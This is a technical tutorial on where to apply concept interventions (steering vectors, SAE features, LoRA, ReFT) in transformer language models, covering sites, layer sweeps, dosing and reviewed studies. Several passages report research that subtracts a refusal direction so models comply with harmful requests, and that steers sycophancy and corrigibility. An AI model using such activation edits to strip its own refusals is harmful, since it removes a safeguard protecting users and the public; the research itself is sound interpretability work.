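# Choosing layers and token positions for concept interventions in language models

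## What a concept intervention changes and where it can act

A concept intervention is a change inside a language model that makes its replies express a chosen concept. In a common demonstration, the model mentions the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the user asks. An instruction in the prompt can produce the same behaviour, but a concept intervention leaves the prompt unchanged. It alters either the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text, or a small part of its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training and reuses for every text.

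Every intervention needs a location, which consists of a site (the component whose output changes), a set of layers (the model repeats the same components in each layer) and a set of tokens (the words and pieces of words into which the model divides text). The location matters because information travels through a model along a few fixed routes, and a change affects only what comes later on those routes.

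### One layer of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector of d numbers, with d equal to 4,096 in a typical model of 7 billion parameters. A stack of layers then updates every token's vector in turn. The residual stream is this running vector at a token. Inside a layer two blocks work one after the other, and each adds its output to the stream:

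u = h + attention output

h′ = u + MLP output

Here h is the residual stream that enters the layer, and h′ is the stream passed to the next layer. These formulas omit the rescaling that most models apply to the vectors around each block.

The attention block computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier tokens, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own smaller queries, keys and values, and an output matrix combines their results into one vector of d numbers, the attention output. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) processes each token's vector separately. Information therefore moves between tokens only through attention, and in a model that generates text it moves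 only from earlier tokens to later ones.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the last token by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Researchers intervene at four sites before this multiplication: the residual stream, the attention output, the output of a single attention head, and the MLP output.

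### From prompt to reply

A model processes its prompt in one pass, unlike its reply. All prompt tokens go through the first layer together, then the second, and so on to the last. At each layer, the model saves every token's keys and values in the KV cache. It then generates the first reply token from the final-layer vector at the last prompt token.

After processing the prompt, the model runs one reply token at a time through all the layers. At each layer, the newest token's query attends over the cached keys and values, so the model doesn't have to process the prompt again. The model also adds the new token's keys and values to the cache. Zhengxuan Wu's blog post *On representation steering* (2025) gives the cache size for a prompt of x tokens as x · (d_k + d_v) · L numbers, where d_k and d_v are the sizes of a key and a value and L is the number of layers.

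Suppose a model has 30 layers and someone edits the residual stream at the fifth prompt token just after layer 10. The edit changes that token's keys and values in layers 11 to 30. Every later token in the prompt and reply attends to them and picks up some of the change in those layers. The first four tokens don't change. If the edit is instead made to the output of layer 30, no attention block remains above it, so the cached keys and values stay the same and the reply does not change. The same late edit at the last prompt token could still change the first token of the reply, but it would affect the rest of the reply only through that token.

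### A definition of an intervention

*ReFT* (Wu, Arora, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines an intervention as a triple ⟨Φ, P, l⟩, where Φ is a function that maps a vector of d numbers to another of the same size, P is a set of token positions, and l is a layer. The model runs as usual up to layer l. Φ(h) then replaces the vector h at each position in P, the vectors at all other positions stay the same, and the remaining layers compute on the result. A method may combine several interventions, provided that no two at the same layer share a position.

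The definition separates the kind of edit from its location. Papers on steering often conflate the two. The definition covers only the residual stream at input positions, but it becomes general if h can also stand for the output of an attention block, a head or an MLP, and P can include reply tokens.

If P contains only prompt tokens, the edit happens once, while the model fills the cache, and influences the reply through the saved keys and values. An edit on reply tokens repeats at every generation step. The difference in running time is tiny, so speed is a poor reason to prefer one location over another. *ReFT* measured a delay of about 0.05 seconds for rank-8 edits at ten layers on the last prompt token, in runs that generated 256 tokens. Zhengxuan Wu estimates that adding a fixed vector at each new token increases the arithmetic in a 7-billion-parameter model by less than 0.0002%.

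### Steering vectors and SAE features

The simplest edit adds a fixed vector v, scaled by a coefficient α:

Φ(h) = h + αv

A common choice for v is the difference in means, which is the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average activation on texts that do not. Another option is to train v directly by adjusting it until the model assigns high probability to replies that contain the concept.

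The coefficient α sets the strength of the intervention. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares steering methods on hundreds of concepts, scales most of its vectors to length 1. It computes α by multiplying an adjustable steering factor by the largest activation of the concept observed at that layer, so a factor of 1 pushes the model about as hard as the strongest natural occurrence of the concept would.

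A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies directions without labelled examples. It is a separate small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations out of a large dictionary of directions, with only a few in use at any one token. Each feature in the dictionary has an encoder direction, which serves to measure how active the feature is, and a decoder direction f, which the autoencoder uses to put the feature back into the activation. Call the measured activity z. Steering by addition treats f like any other steering vector:

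Φ(h) = h + αf

Clamping is the alternative. It sets the feature's activity to a target c, decodes, and then adds back whatever part of h the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Written out in full this looks like a much heavier operation, because h passes through the whole autoencoder. But the reconstruction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and what remains is short:

Φ(h) = h + (c − z)f

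Clamping is thus addition with a coefficient that depends on the token. With a target of 8, the coefficient is 8 at a token where the feature is inactive, 2 where its activation is already 6, and −2 where its activation is 10. Addition with α = 8 uses a coefficient of 8 at all three tokens. Wu and colleagues use addition for their main results because clamping scored lower on average in their tests.

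### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation changes weights. Hu, Shen, Wallis and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep a weight matrix W₀ frozen and train an update that is the product of two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, where the rank r is far smaller than the dimensions of W₀. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, the update has 65,536 trainable numbers against 16.8 million in the matrix itself. As *Don't Forget the Nonlinearity* (2025) writes out, the output for an input x then splits into two parts:

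y = (W₀ + BA)x = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ is the output matrix of an attention block, BAx is added directly to the residual stream with the rest of the attention output. Unlike αv, BAx varies with the token, both in size and in its mixture of r directions. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unmodified model. Many versions also multiply BA by a constant α/r, as in *AILoRA* (2025). This α is a training setting, unrelated to the steering coefficient α in αv.

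LoReFT, the main method in *ReFT*, brings the low-rank idea to activations:

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are r orthogonal unit vectors, so Rh gives the coordinates of h along those r directions. The formula replaces these coordinates with Wh + b, which the adapter computes from h, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. With d = 4,096 and r = 4, one such intervention has 32,772 trainable parameters.

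The other activation edits are reduced forms of LoReFT. Dropping Wh sets the new coordinates to the constants b, which is clamping with the same directions for measuring and editing. Dropping Rh as well leaves h + Rᵀb, a steering vector. *ReFT* tested both reduced forms on arithmetic problems with LLaMA-1 7B, using the layers and positions already chosen for LoReFT. Average accuracy was 31.3% for the steering vector, 37.1% for clamping and 42.6% for full LoReFT. Arithmetic is very different from mentioning a bridge, and the reduced forms have half as many trainable parameters. But all three methods acted at the same locations, so location does not explain every difference between methods.

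### Which locations each family leaves open

| Family | Edit | Site and layer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | h + αv | Any, given activations from that site and layer | Any |
| SAE feature | h + αf, or h + (c − z)f | Those of the dictionary | Any |
| LoRA | W₀x + BAx | Any weight matrix in any layer | All, by default |
| LoReFT | h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | Any layer, usually the residual stream | Any, usually a few prompt tokens |

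Steering vectors offer the most freedom, since computing one for another layer requires only the same texts and a new pair of averages. An SAE feature can be applied at any token position, but it is tied to one site and layer because the autoencoder learned its dictionary from activations there. Steering at layer 10 with a dictionary from layer 20 requires a second autoencoder, which will have its own features and may not include a good match for the concept.

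LoRA has the opposite restriction. It needs a weight matrix to modify, and the residual stream is a running sum with no weights of its own, as *ReFT* points out, so LoRA can change the stream only through the blocks that add to it. LoRA also normally acts on every token in the prompt and the reply, since the model applies the same weights everywhere. With the split form W₀x + BAx, a program can instead compute BAx separately and add it only at chosen tokens. The update can then no longer be merged into the weights, so it requires extra computation that ordinary LoRA avoids by merging. DiReFT, a simplified version of LoReFT, does something similar by applying a LoRA-like update directly to activations at selected positions.

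### How researchers score an intervention

A successful intervention must bring in the concept without ruining the reply. AxBench tests this by intervening on the model while it answers an ordinary request from Alpaca-Eval, a public collection of instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then gives the reply three scores, each 0, 1 or 2. The concept score measures how well the reply incorporates the concept, and a minimal or awkward appearance gets a 1. The instruct score measures only how closely the reply relates to the topic of the request, so a reply full of errors can still get a 2. The fluency score measures whether the text reads naturally.

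The judge answers three separate queries and writes an explanation before each score. When Wu and colleagues tried a single combined query, the judge tended to overlook a missing concept if the reply followed the instruction. They included a fluency score because a model could otherwise score well with disconnected fragments related to both the concept and the request.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept score c, the instruct score i and the fluency score s:

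overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/s)

Subscores of 2, 1 and 1 give an overall score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, below the ordinary average of 1.33. If any subscore is 0, the overall score is 0.

The benchmark's appendix includes example replies to a request to explain natural selection, where the concept was positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences. Steering with an SAE feature produced a cheerful report that described natural selection as a well-attended event. It scored 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, so 1.2 overall. A trained rank-1 intervention at a low steering factor produced a fairly normal explanation that used a playground comparison. It scored 0 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so 0 overall.

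Each reply receives three subscores of 0, 1 or 2, so its overall score can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Because no score falls between 0 and 1, a method that averages 0.5 must have scored 0 on at least half of its replies.

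## Choosing between the residual stream, attention output and MLP output

A fixed steering vector can have the same effect at different sites within a layer. Adding v to the MLP output is equivalent to adding it to the residual stream at the end of the layer, since both change h′ to h′ + v. Similarly, adding v to the attention output is equivalent to adding it to u, the stream halfway through the layer. A single head's output is shorter, often 128 numbers, and is multiplied by that head's part of the output matrix W_O before being added to the stream. Adding a vector to a 128-number head output can therefore change u only within a 128-dimensional subspace of, for example, a 4,096-dimensional stream. These equivalences need a correction in models such as Gemma 2, which rescale a block's output before adding it to the stream.

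The sites differ in what happens to the change next. For methods such as clamping and LoReFT, where the edit depends on the activation, the sites also differ in what the edit can use as input.

| Site | First block to process the change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream between layers | Attention in the next layer | Cannot single out one block's or head's contribution |
| Attention output | MLP in the same layer | Cannot alter the attention pattern of its own layer |
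| Single head's output | MLP in the same layer | As above, and only a small set of directions |
| MLP output | Attention in the next layer | An edit computed from it ignores the rest of the stream |

In practice the vectors differ too, because researchers usually compute each one from activations at the site where they will add it. The norms of those activations also differ between sites, so the same coefficient can produce a small change at one site and a very large one at another.

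### How a constant vector passes through attention

Suppose someone adds s to the residual stream at every token just before an attention block. Leaving out normalisation, the value that one head computes at token j changes from W_V h_j to W_V h_j + W_V s. The head's output at token i is a weighted sum of these values, with attention weights a_ij that sum to one over j:

Σ_j a_ij (W_V h_j + W_V s) = Σ_j a_ij W_V h_j + W_V s

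The output matrix turns the extra term into W_O W_V s. This contribution through the value path is the same at every token and for every text, because every token the head could attend to carries s. If only some tokens carry s, the contribution is multiplied by the share of attention that falls on them, so it depends on the attention pattern.

The vector s also enters the queries and keys, so it can still change the weights a_ij. That would alter the first term on the right of the formula but not the second. The algebra doesn't show how much these changes matter.

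Normalisation makes the result slightly less tidy. Many current models apply RMSNorm before each block, which divides a token's vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight γ. If r_j is the root mean square of h_j + s, the extra term becomes

c_i W_O W_V (γ ⊙ s), with c_i = Σ_j a_ij / r_j

where ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The direction is still fixed, but its size now depends on the attention pattern. Take a head that attends to two tokens, with r equal to 2 and 4. Equal weights give c = 0.375, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give c = 0.475. Normalisation has a second effect: a large s raises r_j, so the original content of the token enters the block at a smaller scale. An oversized coefficient can therefore damage a reply even when the direction is right.

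In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) derive the same form and use it to interpret steering vectors. They project each head's fixed contribution onto the vocabulary and list the tokens it favours most. For a trained refusal vector in Gemma 2 2B, projecting the raw vector gave unrelated fragments, but one head in layer 16 turned it into a vector that favoured words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding".

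### What the route looks like in real models

If attention mostly adds a fixed transform of s, a vector trained just after the attention block should work as well as one trained just before it, because training can add that transform to the vector itself. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for mathematical reasoning in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They trained one steering vector at a time, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and measured mean accuracy on six maths benchmarks. A vector added after the second-to-last layer passes through only the last layer, so they could insert it at different points in that layer and measure how much of its benefit remained.

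In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, inserting the vector after attention preserved over half of the gain. Inserting it into the queries or keys of any single head had little effect, but inserting it into the values of one particular head recovered the rest of the gain. A new vector trained directly after attention scored 38.8%, about the same as the original vector. The unmodified model scored 14.3% under the same sampling.

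The results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were less clear. Inserting the vector after attention preserved about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest. A vector trained at that point still matched the original vector, scoring 19.9% against 11.7% for the unmodified model. Sinii and colleagues leave open whether the original vector bypasses attention in Llama or works through several heads together.

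Most steering takes place in middle layers, where a vector has many more attention blocks ahead of it. Cheng and colleagues traced how such steering affects refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They added a difference-in-means vector at every token to make the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracted it to make them comply with harmful ones. Then they disabled the routes by which the vector could affect later computation, one at a time. To freeze the attention patterns, for example, they ran each generation step once without steering, saved the attention weights, and reused them in the steered run.

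| Route disabled | Average loss of steering performance |
|---|---|
| Attention patterns, frozen at unsteered weights | 8.83% |
| Attention values, frozen at unsteered values | 64.00% |
| Direct contribution of s to the values | 47.00% |
| Direct contribution of s to the MLPs | 45.17% |

Freezing the values is more drastic than freezing the patterns, because it also blocks everything that earlier steered layers have passed on. The last two rows make a fairer comparison, since each removes only s from the input of one kind of block, and their losses are almost equal. Attention patterns did matter in some cases, since freezing them caused a 15% loss for Llama on harmful requests.

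The result did not seem to depend on how the vector was made. In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues also trained two other refusal vectors, which had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other and with the difference in means. All three worked through largely the same connections, overlapping by about 90% or more. The study covers one behaviour and one layer per model, so a concept that depends on where the model attends could behave differently. For refusal, though, an intervention needs to reach both the later attention values and the later MLPs, and any edit that enters the residual stream early enough reaches both.

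### The case for acting after the whole layer

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) arrive at the residual stream by a different argument. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, they ask which activation edit could best imitate fine-tuning. In the gated MLPs of most current models, two matrices expand the incoming vector and a third brings it back to d numbers. For small changes, an edit to the MLP's output can imitate updates to all three matrices, while an edit to its input can imitate updates only to the first two.

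Adila and colleagues next move the edit past the point where the MLP output joins the stream. They call this the post-block output, which is the same place as h′. In a Llama 3.2 model answering Winogrande questions, which ask what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, the MLP output vector was 40 to 70% as long as the block output vector, depending on the layer. They conclude that editing the MLP output before it joins the stream misses what attention and the incoming stream contribute.

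That conclusion applies to adapters, which compute their edit from an input. Moving an adapter from after the MLP to after the block gives it the whole residual stream as input instead of only the MLP output. A fixed vector uses no input, so it doesn't benefit from the move. The 40 to 70% figure is also a weak measure of what an edit would miss. It compares the lengths of two vectors, which is little evidence of how much of the change from fine-tuning passes through each, and the lengths of the parts need not add up to the length of the whole.

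Moving the adapter could also lose something, if the useful signal stands out in the MLP output and gets buried in the full stream. A theorem in the paper states when this happens for linear edits. Let X hold the MLP outputs for a set of data points, and Y the streams to which the model adds them. A post-MLP edit applies a matrix A_p to X, and a post-block edit applies a matrix A to X + Y. With the best choice of A, the relative squared error in imitating the post-MLP edit is

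Σ_i (σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²) sin² θ_i

The σ_i are the singular values of A_p X, which measure the strengths of the patterns that the edit produces across the data points. The angles θ_i measure how far these patterns are from those in X + Y. If a pattern with 90% of the total squared strength has an angle of zero and the remaining 10% is at a right angle, the error is 10%. Post-block steering can therefore replace post-MLP steering when data points that the post-MLP edit changes in similar ways are also similar in the full stream. This tends to hold when the MLP does not rearrange the data much.

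The experiments suggest that the residual stream is a good place to intervene, but they don't show that the choice of site caused the good results. Adila and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters after every block and compared them with full fine-tuning on six question-answering, maths and long-context tasks. On Llama 3.2 1B, the adapters scored an average of 0.2 points below full fine-tuning, while ReFT with the same number of parameters scored 6.5 points below. But ReFT also edits the residual stream, and they applied it at every layer too, so the site cannot explain that difference, and the form of the adapter probably does. On open-ended instructions, the two methods performed almost equally. Llama 3.1 8B had a win rate of 11.00% with the linear post-block adapter and 10.96% with ReFT, with standard errors of around half a point.

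A second set of runs comes closer to a comparison of sites by testing a single trained vector after each block against LoFiT, which trains vectors for selected attention heads. The post-block vectors scored higher on two models and slightly lower on two others. Their largest lead was on Llama 3.1 8B, where they averaged 1.7 points below full fine-tuning and LoFiT averaged 9.2 points below. Most of that lead comes from Winogrande, where LoFiT scored 48.7%, about chance for two-way questions. This looks more like failed training than a limit of the site. Over the other five tasks, the average lead is about 1.5 points, compared with 7.5 over all six.

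### Results that favour attention heads

Interest in attention heads goes back to inference-time intervention (ITI), which Kenneth Li, Oam Patel and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make models answer more truthfully. ITI trains a linear classifier, called a probe, on the output of each head, then adds a steering vector to the heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones. Because the probes rank the heads before any steering, the search stays manageable in a model with a thousand heads.

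In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) used the same approach to compare sites. They studied a form of sycophancy in which a model answers correctly, the user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer. They trained probes on the residual stream, the MLP outputs and every attention head, then steered the model along the probes' directions on TruthfulQA questions. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers that became wrong after the user's challenge.

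| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Heads, probe direction | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| MLP output, probe direction | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| MLP output, random direction | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Steering attention heads clearly worked best in this comparison. In Llama, steering the MLP output along a random direction reduced sycophancy as much as steering it along the probe direction. High probe accuracy also didn't guarantee that steering at a site would work. In Gemma, the best residual-stream probe was 99.6% accurate, yet steering along the residual direction left the rate of switching almost unchanged.

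However, the three sites were not treated equally. Genadi and colleagues searched a grid of head counts and strengths for the attention heads, so head steering could spread many small changes over several layers. In the main comparison, they steered the residual stream and the MLP at only one layer at a time, with strengths guided by a simpler sweep. In a separate test, they steered up to four MLP layers in Llama, and accuracy after the challenge fell from 41.5% with one layer to 36.0% with four. But the strength per layer stayed the same, so using four layers also roughly quadrupled the total steering strength.

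Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering works by reducing the attention these heads pay to the user's disagreement. Editing a head's output can't change that head's attention pattern, which has already been computed, so any reduction in attention would have to occur in later layers. The refusal results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that this indirect effect is minor, although sycophancy under pushback may well depend more on attention than refusal does.

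Steering two sites at unequal strengths can reverse a comparison between them. In *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) steer parallel replies away from each other to make them more varied. They recompute the steering vectors at every token and keep them at right angles to one another. In one test, Gemma 1.1 2B wrote 20 test cases for each of a set of programs, and the score was the percentage of program lines that at least one test case ran. They compared steering attention, just before the output matrix, with steering a second site, which they call the MLP output in the text and the residual stream in the table.

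At sampling temperature 1.0 and the weaker of two strengths, the second site scored 33.5% and attention output scored 10.0%. At the stronger setting, the second site fell to 0.05% and attention output rose to 34.8%. Testing only one strength could therefore have made either site look far better than the other. With the better strength for each, they were nearly level, although attention output led by about 8 points at the two lowest temperatures.

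Zhu and colleagues take the collapse as evidence that attention tolerates stronger perturbations. Vector length may explain much of it, because the method scales each vector to the activations at the chosen site. Suppose the attention output is a tenth as long as the residual stream. Adding a vector half as long as the attention output then moves the stream by at most 5% of its length, compared with 50% for a vector half as long as the stream. Zhu and colleagues tested only two strengths per site, which is too few to tell whether attention is more robust or was just perturbed less. They were also aiming for variety, and a site that suits many different directions may not suit a single concept.

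*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats heads and MLPs more evenly, and attention no longer has a clear advantage. Each coordinate of an activation multiplies one column of the next weight matrix, so different coordinates of the same head can push the output towards different words. The paper tests this by steering single coordinates in one head of LLaMA 2 7B Chat. On yes-or-no questions, the unmodified model got 70.5% right, and the best method that steered whole heads got 73.7%. Steering one coordinate gave 74.5%, and steering other coordinates made the model worse.

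AUSteer picks up to 100 coordinates whose activations differ most consistently between good and bad answers, then scales them up or down. It was tested on attention heads and on MLPs, with the number of coordinates and the strength tuned. Averaged over five reasoning and maths tasks, the MLP version scored higher on LLaMA 2 7B (61.3% against 59.6%) and Gemma 2 9B (84.0% against 82.8%), while the head version scored higher on Qwen 3 8B (83.2% against 81.5%). When a judge model compared steered open-ended replies with the originals, the MLP version showed the larger improvement on all three models. AUSteer scales existing activations, so the equivalence between sites for fixed vectors does not apply to it.

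Feng and colleagues also ran ITI and contrastive activation addition (CAA), with a hyperparameter search for each. CAA adds a difference-in-means vector to the residual stream. The averages were 59.0% for ITI and 58.5% for CAA on LLaMA 2, 81.2% and 81.1% on Gemma 2, and 80.2% and 80.6% on Qwen 3. Neither attention heads nor the residual stream had a consistent advantage, though the two methods differ in more than where they intervene.

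### A decision rule

The residual stream between layers is the default place to add a fixed vector. Using it involves the fewest choices, a change there can affect every later block, and comparisons that tune each location more evenly show no reliable gain from intervening elsewhere. It is also the default for a trained adapter, unless the signal the adapter uses is clear in the MLP output and hard to recover from the full stream.

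Attention heads are worth trying when no coefficient in the residual stream produces the concept in fluent text, or when the behaviour depends on particular earlier tokens, such as a user's objection. Using them means searching over the number of heads as well as the strength. The MLP output is worth testing separately when the method rescales existing activations or selects single coordinates, or when the only suitable SAE dictionary was trained on MLP outputs.

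A fair comparison between sites needs a separate coefficient search for each one, with the same number of trials. It also helps to record the norm of the resulting change to the residual stream as a fraction of the stream's norm, so that a head vector and a residual vector with the same nominal coefficient can be compared on one scale.

A few signs suggest that a site, or the vector computed there, is a poor choice:

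- A random vector of the same length works about as well as the concept vector.
- The concept score does not rise steadily with the coefficient, or reversing the vector's sign fails to reverse the effect. Genadi and colleagues saw erratic responses of this kind in the residual stream and MLPs.
- Fluency collapses before the concept appears, or the usable range of coefficients is so narrow that a small increase ruins the reply.
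- The only evidence for the site is an accurate probe.

The first three can also come from a bad layer or a badly estimated vector, so it makes sense to try a few other layers before giving up on the site.

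## Running a layer sweep

Once the site is fixed, the most direct way to choose a layer is to try several. A layer sweep applies the same kind of intervention at each candidate layer in turn and scores the replies. A sweep can still lead to a poor choice, mostly because the effective strength of an intervention changes with depth.

### The steps

1. List the candidate layers. In a 32-layer model, every third layer from 5 to 26 gives eight candidates, and a second round can fill in the layers around the best one. Cheaper selection rules can shorten the list before anyone generates a reply.
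2. Make a vector for each candidate. With difference-in-means vectors, eight cost little more than one. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) uses this approach on models of up to 70 billion parameters and adds each vector at the layer it came from. Trained vectors need a separate training run per layer. Some programs count the embeddings as layer 0 and others start with the first block, so extraction and steering must use the same numbering.
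3. Set a grid of coefficients. Five values, each double the last, cover a wide range. Zero belongs in the grid too, as it gives the scores of the unmodified model.
4. Collect development prompts. These should resemble the requests the model will receive, and none should come from the texts behind the vector. If the behaviour is sometimes wrong, as refusal is, the set needs prompts where it would be wrong.
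5. Generate a reply for every combination of layer, coefficient and prompt, and score the concept and the quality separately. Eight layers, five nonzero coefficients and 40 prompts make 1,600 replies, or 4,800 judge queries with AxBench's three scores.
6. Select the layer and coefficient as a pair, using the mean overall score. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, a mean over 40 prompts has a standard error of about 0.13, so a lead of 0.1 means little. Adjacent layers usually behave alike, since their streams differ only by what one layer adds. A layer with good neighbours is therefore a safer choice than an isolated peak.
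7. Test that one pair on unseen prompts, alongside the unmodified model and a random vector of the same length. The winning development score tends to be too high, because picking the best of many noisy scores favours lucky ones.

### Why layer and coefficient need a joint search

The residual stream is a running sum, and it usually gets longer as more layers add to it. A fixed coefficient then makes a smaller relative change in later layers. The size of the change relative to the stream can be called the dose:

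dose = ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖

In an invented example, the steering vectors have length 1, and the residual stream has a norm of 80 at layer 10 and 240 at layer 25.

| Coefficient | Dose at layer 10 | Dose at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 120 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose layers 10 and 25 work equally well, each at its best with a dose of 0.50. A sweep that uses the same coefficient for both can still make either one look better. At a coefficient of 40, layer 10 would score higher, because the vector added at layer 25 is too weak to have much effect. At 120, layer 25 would score higher, because the change at layer 10 is longer than the stream itself and probably ruins the reply.

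The alternative is to fix the dose δ and scale the coefficient by the norm of the activations:

Φ(h) = h + δ‖h‖v̂

Here v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. A dose of 0.50 now means a coefficient of 40 at layer 10 and 120 at layer 25. The norm can be either the current token's or a typical value for the layer. The coefficient varies from token to token in the first case and stays constant within a layer in the second. The median is a safer typical value than the mean, because a few tokens, often including the first, can have norms far above the rest. AxBench's steering factor also adjusts to the layer, but it uses the concept's largest activation there instead of the norm of the residual stream.

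The length of a raw difference-in-means vector v changes with depth, as does the length of the activation h, so a multiplier of 1 gives a dose, ‖v‖/‖h‖, that may rise or fall from one layer to the next.

Norm scaling makes the grid fairer, but the grid is still needed because later blocks may respond more strongly to the same dose at one layer than at another. Large doses also shrink the original content when the stream is normalised. If v̂ is orthogonal to h, the original part of the stream shrinks to 1/√(1 + δ²) of its usual scale, which is 89% at δ = 0.5 and 55% at δ = 1.5.

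A search over layers alone can miss a great deal. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors, which are meant to make a model perform a task, such as giving the antonym of a word, without examples in the prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that contain examples. Da Silva and colleagues added it to the residual stream at a single layer, trying every layer in turn.

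With a coefficient of 1 and two options for the number of heads, function vectors reached 90% of the accuracy of a prompt with five examples in 20% of model-task pairs. With eight coefficients from 0.5 to 64 and eight head counts from 2 to 1,024, they reached that level in 52%. For about a third of the pairs, someone using the narrower search would have wrongly concluded that no layer works. Some of the increase is probably due to chance, because the wider search took the best of 64 settings per layer instead of two and used the same 50 word pairs to choose settings and report accuracy. Both the coefficients and the head counts changed between the searches, so the increase can't be attributed to the coefficient alone.

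### The sweep behind contrastive activation addition

Many later steering experiments follow the design that Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues used in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They steered the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and corrigibility (willingness to accept changes from developers).

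The examples were questions with two possible answers, A and B. Each question appeared twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once with the other letter. The two copies differed only in that letter, so subtracting one copy's activations from the other's at the letter's position removed most of what was specific to the question. Averaging these differences over all the pairs gave one vector per layer.

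They added each vector at its own layer with multipliers of −1 and 1, then measured the probability the model gave to the answer matching the behaviour on 50 new questions. Covering all 32 layers of the 7B model took 448 settings. This was practical because the score depends on a single token, so each question needs only one pass through the model.

Layer 13 and its neighbours had the largest effect in the 7B model, and layer 14 or 15 was usually best in the 13B model, which has 40 layers. As a fraction of depth, the peak was about 40% of the way up the 7B model and slightly lower in the 13B model. The effects were often substantial. For example, at layer 13 of the 13B model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with a multiplier of 1 and 0.45 with a multiplier of −1.

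The seven behaviours peaked at similar layers, which suggests one sweep could serve many concepts. But every test had the same format, so the shared peak may partly reflect the layers where Llama 2 selects an answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues also used only one strength in each direction, and picked the layer on the same 50 questions they used to report results. Reusing the questions probably didn't change the choice of layer much, because the peak was so broad, but it may have made the effects look slightly larger.

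### Why middle layers often work

A good layer is late enough that the model has already computed the concept and early enough that the remaining layers can use it. In the first few layers, the residual stream at a token mostly reflects the token and its immediate context. A difference in means from those layers may capture the wording of the examples instead of the concept they share.

Panickssery and colleagues saw this change in Llama 2 when they plotted the activations from their paired questions in two dimensions. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. The activations always separated by answer letter, but they began to separate by behaviour only about a third of the way up the model. For refusal in the 7B model, the split by behaviour was missing at layer 9 and clear at layer 10. Steering worked best about three layers later.

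If a vector is added after layer 13 of a 32-layer model, the remaining 19 layers can turn a general push towards a topic into words that suit the current sentence. A vector added after layer 30 passes through only two more layers, so it acts almost directly on the next-token scores and may raise the probability of "bridge" even where a noun would be ungrammatical.

The usual sweep changes both the layer the vector comes from and the layer where it is added, so a failure at an early layer can have two causes. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) treats identifying a representation and controlling the model with it as separate steps, and the two don't have to use the same layer. A useful check is to add the vector from a layer that works at the layer that fails. If it works there too, the early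 layer was a bad source but an acceptable place to steer.

Sinii and colleagues found that training can partly make up for adding a vector late, just before the last layer. The case for middle layers is stronger for difference-in-means vectors, because they aren't trained to work with the layers that follow.

### How far the best layer moves

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the best layer depends on more than depth, so one sweep may not be enough to choose a layer for most models. The study steered three models towards four behaviours and tried three layers for each pairing of model and behaviour. Its main subject is curvature, meaning how abruptly the model's output responds to small changes in the steering vector. For this comparison, it kept only the part of each difference-in-means vector that lay along the least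 sensitive directions.

The table lists the layers tested, with the best in bold. The number in brackets is the share of inputs for which steering at the best layer pushed the first reply token in the wrong direction, averaged over ten coefficients.

| Target behaviour | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 7, 14, **21** (0%) | 8, **16**, 24 (50%) | 8, **15**, 21 (47%) |
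| Correcting misconceptions | 10, **14**, 16 (50%) | 10, **14**, 16 (25%) | **19**, 20, 21 (59%) |
| Respectful replies | **10**, 16, 22 (36%) | 10, 12, **20** (63%) | 8, 15, **21** (66%) |
| Refusing harmful requests | 10, 16, **20** (71%) | **10**, 16, 20 (31%) | **8**, 10, 12 (25%) |

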